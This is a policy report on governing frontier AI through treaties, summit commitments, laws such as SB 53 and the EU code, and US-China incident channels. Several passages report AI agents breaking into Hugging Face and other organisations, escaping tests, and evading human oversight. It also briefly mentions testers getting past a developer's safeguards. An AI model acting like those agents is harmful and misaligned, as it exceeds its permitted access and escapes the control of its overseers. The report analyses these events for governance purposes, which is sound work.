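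Tacit acceptance speeds up amendments by counting a state's silence as consent. Normally, an amendment binds a state only after the state has accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted tacit acceptance in its 1974 safety convention because amendments to the previous convention had repeatedly failed to get enough acceptances. The table traces an amendment that requires exporters to verify the weight of a packed container before it goes on a ship.

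| Step | Rule | Container-weight amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | IMO circulates the text at least six months before the vote | Its safety committee approved a draft in May 2014 |
| Adoption | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must agree | 21 November 2014 |
| Time to object | The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage | Too few had objected by 1 January 2016 |
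| Legal force | Six months later, it binds every party that has not objected | 1 July 2016 |

The last three steps took just over 19 months, and no parliament could delay other countries by failing to vote. Reaching the first step took much longer. The hull of the container ship *MSC Napoli* broke in the English Channel in January 2007, and investigators found that many containers on deck did not match their declared weights. Seven years passed before the committee approved a draft. Tacit acceptance does not speed up that earlier stage or the original treaty's entry into force, which took five and a half years.

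The Montreal Protocol has an even quicker procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide, and the change normally binds all parties six months after they receive notice. A party can opt out only by leaving the treaty.

Frontier AI would need something like this, because even 19 months is close to the 20 months a typical national AI law takes. A treaty could put computing thresholds, test methods and incident forms in a technical annex and let the parties update them quickly. Under the AI convention, by contrast, every party must accept an amendment before it can take effect 30 days later, so each new member makes the treaty harder to change.

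### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A quick treaty does little good if nobody changes their behaviour. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in PNAS, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian questions and shipping mostly did not.

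They also compared the treaties' designs. Of the features negotiators could control, only enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to make the weaker kinds of treaty more effective. When treaties worked, they seemed to do so by changing what governments considered normal rather than through slow legal processes.

This is the broadest evidence available, but 224 studies can cover only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Governments also choose which treaties to join. A human rights treaty can look more effective than it is if the countries that ratify it already treat people well, and less effective if they join because they have a serious problem. An average also hides exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty under which countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it controls.

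For frontier AI, the findings count against a treaty with principles but no enforcement, like the Council of Europe's. This kind of treaty may be among the least useful, although it is the quickest to write. The findings are more favorable to Belfield's chip agreement, but that would take much longer to negotiate.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The modern taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of 1915 to 1918. He contrasts these cases with climate change, where scientists broadly agree on the problem but governments struggle to act because the crisis develops slowly. He sees AI as developing fast, but with no consensus on the problem and even less willingness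 to act together.

History supports him more on whether institutions appear than on when. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. The full ban on chemical weapons came in 1993, 75 years after the First World War ended. Covid-19 led to a treaty that was still incomplete when governments adopted it.

A near-catastrophe can also speed up a treaty. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of war at one in three or more, according to sources that Finke cites. Nine months later, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They had discussed a ban since 1958, so the crisis revived an existing negotiation. Finke argues that states later accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed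 in the danger.

### How frontier AI compares

AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in July 2026 and earlier, but nobody died and the companies could still stop the agents. Experts had finished a draft treaty four months after Chernobyl, whereas Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions four months after the Hugging Face attack. A worse incident might make states move faster, and Chesterman notes that concerns about cybersecurity were already starting to change attitudes in mid-2026. But a worse incident could also make governments keener to own the most capable models, just as they became keener to own nuclear weapons after 1945.

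The small number of developers and host countries should help, as it did with CFCs, but it also gives a few governments the power to block a treaty. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty required the same share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the United States, which has 75%, could bring it into force alone, and the treaty could not take effect without it. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify would be fairer, but it would give each of them the kind of veto that has kept the nuclear test ban treaty from taking effect.

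Negotiators could draw on existing texts for only part of a treaty. A common duty to report serious incidents could start from Californian and EU law, much as the Chernobyl treaty started from the IAEA's guidelines. No comparable text defines which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and the long argument over "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons suggests that agreeing on one could take years.

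No existing organisation is ready to take on the work either. The IAEA had a board that could order a draft within weeks, and the shipping agency has a committee that regularly amends its rules. Neither the UN's Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue has a comparable role. The General Assembly could create a negotiating committee by majority vote, as it did for cybercrime. That would prevent any one country from blocking the talks, but the United States or China could still decline to join the resulting treaty.

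How much the parties have to give up may matter more than any of these conditions. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, but a frontier developer that has to delay its best model has nothing equivalent to sell. Governments that see AI as a source of military power would also give something up by accepting limits. Both would give up much less under a duty to warn other countries about an escaped agent, which resembles the 1986 convention more closely than any other proposal does. Governments would probably insist on the same exception, which would let each of them decide whether to report accidents with military systems.

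## Whether summit commitments have become binding rules

No treaty limits frontier AI, but a summit promise can still become binding if a legislature later writes it into law. The best candidate so far is the promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks. Rules in the EU, California and New York now call for such frameworks. Most of this would probably have happened without Seoul, because the leading developers already had frameworks and California's legislature was already considering a bill that required something similar. Seoul mainly spread the practice to other companies.

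The clearest evidence that a summit influenced a law would be a citation of the summit in the law or its preparatory documents. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because the drafters of both texts may have copied a third text. The fact that a law came after a summit shows very little by itself.

### What the summits and the G7 have produced

| Summit | Governments' text | Companies' promises | Did the US and China sign? |
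|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Four developers would open models to testing before release | Both |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration by 10 countries and the EU; ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | Safety frameworks from 16 companies, later 20 | US only |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries | No new pledge on frontier safety | China only |
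| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Publish data on how people use AI; test models in more languages | Both |

The Bletchley Declaration recognised that frontier models could cause serious harm and called for cooperation on the science. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* gives the number of signatories. Six months later, fewer leaders signed the Seoul Declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China's government signed nothing in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai joined the company commitments.

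Ministers in Seoul also aimed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. These risks included models that could evade human oversight or help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. Neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi summit produced the thresholds.

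The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, for partly opposite reasons. In his speech at the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough.

The New Delhi Declaration contains only voluntary initiatives, with no concrete commitments. The United States and China both endorsed it (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The fifth summit will be held in Switzerland in 2027, so it has not yet produced a text to trace.

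The G7 has worked on AI alongside the summits. In October 2023, two days before Bletchley, its leaders published the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 things developers of advanced AI should do, such as testing their models and reporting the models' limitations. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which calls for a safer internet for children, with chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age. Beyond child safety, the AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues.

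### What the Seoul commitments have in common with later law

The companies in Seoul promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below them. If they could not do so for a model, they would not develop or deploy it. They had until the Paris summit to publish a framework covering these promises. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary and lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons.

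The table compares the Seoul text with two later ones, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. The EU code, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. SB 53 became law in September 2025.

| Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give the framework to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Publish the framework and comply with it |
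| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define which levels of risk are acceptable | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model |
| Explain changes to the framework publicly | Record how and why the framework changed | Publish important changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
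| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to a safe one and for cases where no suitable evaluator is available | Describe how the company uses outside evaluators |
| No deadline for reporting incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous is the most demanding part of the Seoul text. It has a close equivalent in the EU code but none in SB 53, which leaves the decision to the company. However, California did add a duty to comply, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, although what would count as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

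#### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act itself was not based on the Seoul commitments, since EU governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced them. As *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* points out, the Act does not strictly require a safety framework. The code turns the Act's broad duties for the most powerful models into a safety framework.

The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

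Under the Act, the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when it organises the drafting of codes. This encouraged the drafters to use the Seoul text without naming it, and the similarities suggest that they may have. But they could also have learned from the companies' own frameworks, and they had to make the Act's duties specific anyway. Without Seoul, the EU would probably still have a code built around safety frameworks, perhaps with different language on when to stop.

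#### California and New York

The California Legislature gave its reasons for *SB 53* (2025) in the law's findings, which describe safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. The Legislature added that reporting had to become mandatory because not all developers reported enough. The findings credit the governor's expert working group but do not mention Seoul or any other summit.

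The idea also appeared in a Californian bill before the Seoul summit. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, was introduced in February 2024 and would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", which is much the same as a framework.

New York's RAISE Act draws on the Californian bills. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an earlier version defined the models it covered by computing power and training cost, much as SB 1047 had. The final version adopted SB 53's criteria instead. New York's drafters also dropped mandatory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections. The act can therefore be traced to California through specific wording, but to Seoul only through a general resemblance.

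#### The frameworks that came before Seoul

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. When the UK government announced the commitments, it acknowledged that some frameworks already existed, saying that companies would publish theirs "where they have not done so already".

These dates make it less likely that the Seoul summit started the practice, but the summits as a whole may still have done so. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic's framework was already out when the companies published those policies, but OpenAI's came a month after the summit. Google DeepMind may have timed its own for the Seoul summit.

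The Seoul summit's effect is easier to see among the companies that had no framework before it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published one in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. Some might have done so anyway, since drafts of the EU code already called for frameworks, but the summit deadline best explains why so many appeared at once.

This probably made legislation a little easier. A legislature will meet less resistance to making a practice compulsory if most of the industry already follows it. CSIS finds that the strictest American bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Still, most of the companies that mattered for California's law didn't need the Seoul summit to persuade them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers that Californian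 and EU law now cover. Of these four, only xAI had no framework before Seoul.

#### A shared group of experts and companies

CSIS attributes the similarities between the laws to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all of them at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the EU code's measures on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the California report behind SB 53. CSIS considers President Biden's executive order of October 2023 the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance. Most of the state bills still use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

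This account is more convincing than one in which the Seoul summit commitments led directly to California's legislation. It still allows the summits some influence, because these people and companies met there, among other places.

The Bletchley summit may have a more direct connection to SB 53. Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said the law's incident-reporting provisions drew partly on the international AI safety report, which the summit had commissioned. The evidence is weak because the participants were anonymous and the law's findings do not cite the report. If the participants are right, the summit helped a legislature by commissioning research rather than by getting anyone to sign a declaration.

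South Korea is the country most likely to have legislated sooner because of a summit. It co-hosted the Seoul meeting in May 2024 and passed its AI Basic Act that December. The summit may have drawn more attention to AI regulation, but a new parliament had also just begun its term, which explains the timing at least as well.

### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other eight included Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories the paper names. An older list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices.

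Mistral pledged to publish a framework by the Paris summit but did not, which is awkward for the summit organisers because the company is French. It has since signed the EU code, so it will have to give the AI Office a framework under EU law if one of its models counts as a systemic risk.

#### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, have made the most detailed study of the 12 frameworks. They scored each on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores and quoted the relevant framework. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

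These scores measure companies against criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed deadly risks for decades. The Seoul text asked for much less, so the scores do not mean that companies kept 18% of their Seoul promises. SaferAI also helped develop the standard it used to score the companies. The study covers only what companies have written down, so a score could understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice.

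Comparing the companies with each other avoids some of these problems. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company gets 20%. The median score for appointing a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, although doing so takes no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

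In the Seoul text, the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, and that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies had also promised to explain any changes, but several weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

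Vague wording matters more now that California can fine a company under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. If a developer says only that it "may consider" a pause, it would be difficult to show that it violated its framework. The law may even encourage vague wording, because precise promises carry more legal risk.

Two other assessments also found large differences between companies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades companies on the Seoul promises in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to CSIS. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on earlier promises to the US government. The six highest scorers each reached at least 66%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier AI.

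The White House study's figures cannot be compared with SaferAI's, because the promises and the scoring were different, but the study offers a useful explanation for the gap between companies. Those that signed first, in July 2023, generally did better than those that signed two months later, although both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. The study's hypothesis is that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If the same is true of the Seoul commitments, the companies that kept their promises were often those that had to change least.

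### The safety institutes and their legal powers

Chesterman credits the Bletchley summit with launching AI safety institutes on several continents. These are government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's institute a week before the summit, and it grew out of a taskforce that had existed since mid-2023. The United States announced its institute at the summit.

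Other countries followed, and in September 2024 Belfield listed an international network of institutes from ten countries and the EU's AI Office. The same governments signed the Seoul Declaration, which suggests that the summits shaped the network's membership. Britain would probably have had an institute without the Bletchley summit, and President Biden's executive order had already given the US standards agency work on AI testing. Without the summits, the other countries would have had less reason to set up institutes so soon.

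Most of these institutes depend on companies' consent. Nearly six months after four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, three had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute had no legal power to require it.

Access has improved since then. The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But these agreements are also voluntary, and the institute's place in government looks uncertain. The executive order of June 2026 on early access to models put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gave the standards agency that houses the institute only a consultative role. When the US government restricted Anthropic's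 models that month, it used export controls rather than any power of the institute.

Both governments also renamed their institutes in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS treats this as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. Neither institute had any powers to lose, but the renaming shows how easily a government can redirect a body that no statute protects.

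South Korea's AI Basic Act does provide for an institute. Its job is to research risks and develop ways to evaluate them, while the science ministry can order a company to correct a violation. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, but they come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed more than two years before Bletchley. So no institute has yet turned the Bletchley pledge on testing into a legal duty.

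Britain could make the testing commitment from the Bletchley summit binding by giving its AI institute legal powers. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* proposes that the institute evaluate all models before release and be able to delay or block them, with standards set through secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly than an act of Parliament. The testing that companies accepted voluntarily at Bletchley would become a condition for selling a model in Britain, and developers would probably resist that much harder than they resisted the original pledge.

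### The G7 code and the OECD's reporting scheme

The Hiroshima code led to a reporting scheme, but evidently not to a law that enforces the code. The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025 at the G7's request. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, but they can decline to take part, and the scheme has no penalty for misleading answers.

Japan comes closest to having a national law that relies on the G7's code. It led the G7's work in 2023, and its AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. The code is an obvious example of such a norm, but the act does not name it or penalize companies that ignore the guidelines. Because Japan's government did so much to write the code, it would probably have given its companies similar advice anyway.

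The EU AI Act's reference to "international approaches" could cover the G7's Hiroshima code as well as the Seoul commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. A company could mention the Hiroshima code there but would not have to. Neither law requires companies to complete the OECD's questionnaire or treats a completed one as proof of compliance.

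The scheme could still save work if more regulators used it. Governments updated it in May 2026 to include more data sources. Participants in the Brookings discussion also described efforts to get countries to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. New York and California have already coordinated on how to define an incident. If they and the EU also used the OECD's categories, a developer could describe an incident in the same terms to all three. Each government would then have written a voluntary international text into binding law, but there is no sign that any has committed to doing so.

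### From safety to investment

Critics complain that the summits have abandoned their original subject. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers in Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, just when the Seoul frameworks were due. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that people in New Delhi discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of these topics appeared in the official outcome. Some policymakers told Nolan that New Delhi continued a shift from governance to commerce that began in Paris.

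The investment promises were larger than the safety ones. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them. Reliance's money is spread over seven years and Adani's runs to 2035, so an investment pledge can be as hard to hold a company to as a safety pledge.

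The hosts reply that a wider agenda gives more countries a reason to take part. India presented its declaration as a way to share AI's benefits fairly, and about three times as many countries and organisations endorsed it as had signed at Bletchley. Part of the increase reflects the guest list, since Britain had invited fewer than 30 countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris despite the wider agenda there. Both the United States and China had signed at Bletchley, where the agenda was devoted to safety.

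The United States resumed signing summit declarations at New Delhi, but the text required very little of it. At the same summit, the White House's science adviser rejected global governance of AI outright. Because the United States could endorse the declaration while holding that position, its signature is little evidence of which rules it would accept.

The wider agenda did produce a useful safety commitment. Companies promised in New Delhi to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages, where models may be less safe. A summit of only the main AI powers might have paid less attention to this problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements.

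Legislators evidently stayed focused on safety even after the summits changed subject. The EU finished its code five months after Paris, and California and New York passed their laws later the same year. But some of the companies that missed the Paris deadline are too small for California's law to cover. Unless another law applies to them, they will face little pressure to publish a framework if the hosts of later summits do not ask for one.

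## Whether the United States, China and the leading companies will take part

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If every other UN member accepted a limit on frontier AI, it would cover about a tenth of that computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors could continue as before, and an agent that escaped from one of their tests could still break into a hospital's computer systems in a country that had signed. The United States and China have so far agreed to warn each other about accidents, but not to limit what their developers build.

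### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. In 2024, a US delegation went to Switzerland hoping to set up an emergency channel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. By Sullivan's account, the Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in spring 2026, whose potential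 use in cyberattacks alarmed officials in both capitals.

The United States and China took opposite positions on global governance at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two days later, Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said a new dialogue on AI would meet by November. Washington can agree to a direct line to Beijing and still reject global governance, because the line has no authority over US companies.

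The United States and China then continued to both cooperate and compete. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

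On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as first applying this to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". A commander who approved an attack and then let an AI system choose every target would break only the broader promise. Neither version appeared in the written statements after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so other governments cannot tell which one the leaders meant.

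Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He may accept rules that he negotiates with Xi but reject rules that other governments help write.

A binding treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the US senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. Even if the Democrats were united, they could need as many as 11 Republicans. The president could avoid the Senate by making an agreement on his own authority, but his successor could abandon it.

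### What the incident channel still needs

By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed somewhat about what should count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The threshold Chan expected would produce fewer alerts, but some would come too late to prevent the damage.

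Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this of frontier developers, and reports under California's SB 53 go to the state. China's rules on generative AI would not cover many models that are still being tested.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a warning could take a week or more. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government could not have told Beijing where the attack came from before then unless it had found out for itself. In the meantime, Chinese officials might have suspected a deliberate American attack, the kind of misunderstanding the channel is supposed to prevent.

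Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal how an agent escaped, which could help a rival government attack the same company. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

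### China's own organisation

China has moved faster on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later, including ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that more followed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Brunei. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organization had 38 founding members.

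The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress had approved the agreement three days earlier, less than four months after the signing. The EU took 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after signing it. An AI treaty can evidently move quickly when one government leads it and the others give up little by joining.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is independent, so it will not be part of the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical AI among the new organisation's aims. The organisation also plans to work on technical standards and on making systems compatible.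 Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the global South. None of these aims or plans would give it the power to inspect developers or limit the models they train.

The organisation could still affect frontier AI through its standards. If 38 countries adopted test methods written in Shanghai, developers wanting to sell in those countries would have a reason to use them, and a later agreement with Washington would have to reconcile two sets of tests. But membership of the Chinese and US-led groups still overlaps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, in June and signed China's agreement in July.

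### Why each side might refuse a limit

A government can want a limit on frontier AI and still refuse to accept one. Suppose the United States and China would both benefit from slowing down together, but either would lose badly by slowing down alone. The numbers in the table are invented, and zero represents the result if both countries ignore the limit.

| | China keeps to the limit | China ignores the limit |
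|---|---|---|
| US keeps to the limit | US 2, China 2 | US −3, China 3 |
| US ignores the limit | US 3, China −3 | US 0, China 0 |

If China keeps to the limit, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 3 by ignoring it. If China ignores the limit, the United States gets −3 by keeping to it and 0 by ignoring it. The United States does better by ignoring the limit in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both ignore it and get 0 when they could each have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty does not solve it if neither government can see what the other is doing.

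Verification can solve part of this problem. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret violation with probability *p*, and that a government they catch gets −1 because its rival speeds up and its trading partners punish it. Cheating on a partner that complies is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 3 − 4*p*, on average. That falls below 2 once *p* exceeds 0.25, so inspectors would need to catch only just over one violation in four.

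The required detection rate rises quickly with the value of winning the race. If a government valued winning at 10 instead of 3, inspectors would have to catch about 73% of violations. Leaders who think, as Trump does, that their country has to win the race will demand much better inspections than leaders who expect a small commercial advantage.

Even good inspections would not make the two governments trust each other. With the original numbers and a detection rate of 50%, a government that cheats alone averages 1, while one that complies alone averages −1.5, assuming it goes back to 0 when inspectors catch the other side. Each government would then do best to match what it expected the other to do, whether that was complying or racing. Regular talks could help by giving each side some evidence of what the other intends.

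Side payments help most when a limit favours one side. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A limit that preserved this gap might suit the United States much better than China. If a shared limit were worth 5 to the United States and −1 to China, a transfer worth 3 would leave both with 2. Both would still need inspections, since each could gain more by cheating.

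Access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for taking part, and China's behaviour in Switzerland suggests that it would ask for it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries also discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Discussing the two subjects together makes such an exchange easier to arrange, but it also exposes the AI talks to any dispute about trade. Washington has since tightened its chip controls. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it wanted to build its own. He thought that China was many years behind, but if he is wrong, the United States will soon have less to offer.

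A shared fear of accidents can change the result without any payment. Suppose each government expects racing to cause accidents at home that lower its payoff by *c*. If *c* is above 1, a government no longer gains by cheating on a partner that complies. If *c* is above 3, it does better by keeping to the limit even if the other side does not. However, only accidents that a government could prevent through its own restraint count towards *c*. American fear of a Chinese model is a reason to want China to stop, but it may also be a reason for the United States to speed up.

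In the table, each government decides only once. In practice, either could watch the other for a year and then change its own decision, which makes cooperation easier unless one expects a short lead to become permanent. The incident channel avoids most of this problem because neither country has to give up a model to send a warning.

### How a limit could end

Governments may also be more willing to accept a limit if they know how they can get out of it. Finke studies this for his proposed cap on training compute, which he assumes China and the members of NATO would accept. He ranks four things governments would want from a condition for raising the cap. In order of priority, it should track whether AI has become safer (accuracy), leave governments some control over their own decisions (sovereignty), be something all parties can check (verifiability) and have worked in earlier treaties (precedent).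 The table gives some of his assessments.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest to define, partly because governments may fear different things. A government that fears engineered pandemics could require capable models to resist misuse in a public challenge like one Finke cites, in which several testers got past a developer's safeguards in all ten test cases within five days. That would do little to reassure a government mainly worried about AI systems acting on their own or about mass unemployment. Finke would therefore require the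 final conditions to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.

Finke recommends a first term of five years. If governments could not agree by then on the conditions for raising the cap, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that the remaining members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

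Notice of withdrawal would be less useful if a government could secretly build the data centre before announcing that it was leaving. Withdrawals from earlier treaties have also caused trouble. The United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and other governments still dispute whether North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

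His proposal assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that people "have to be careful" with AI, but he has also called it "almost completely good".

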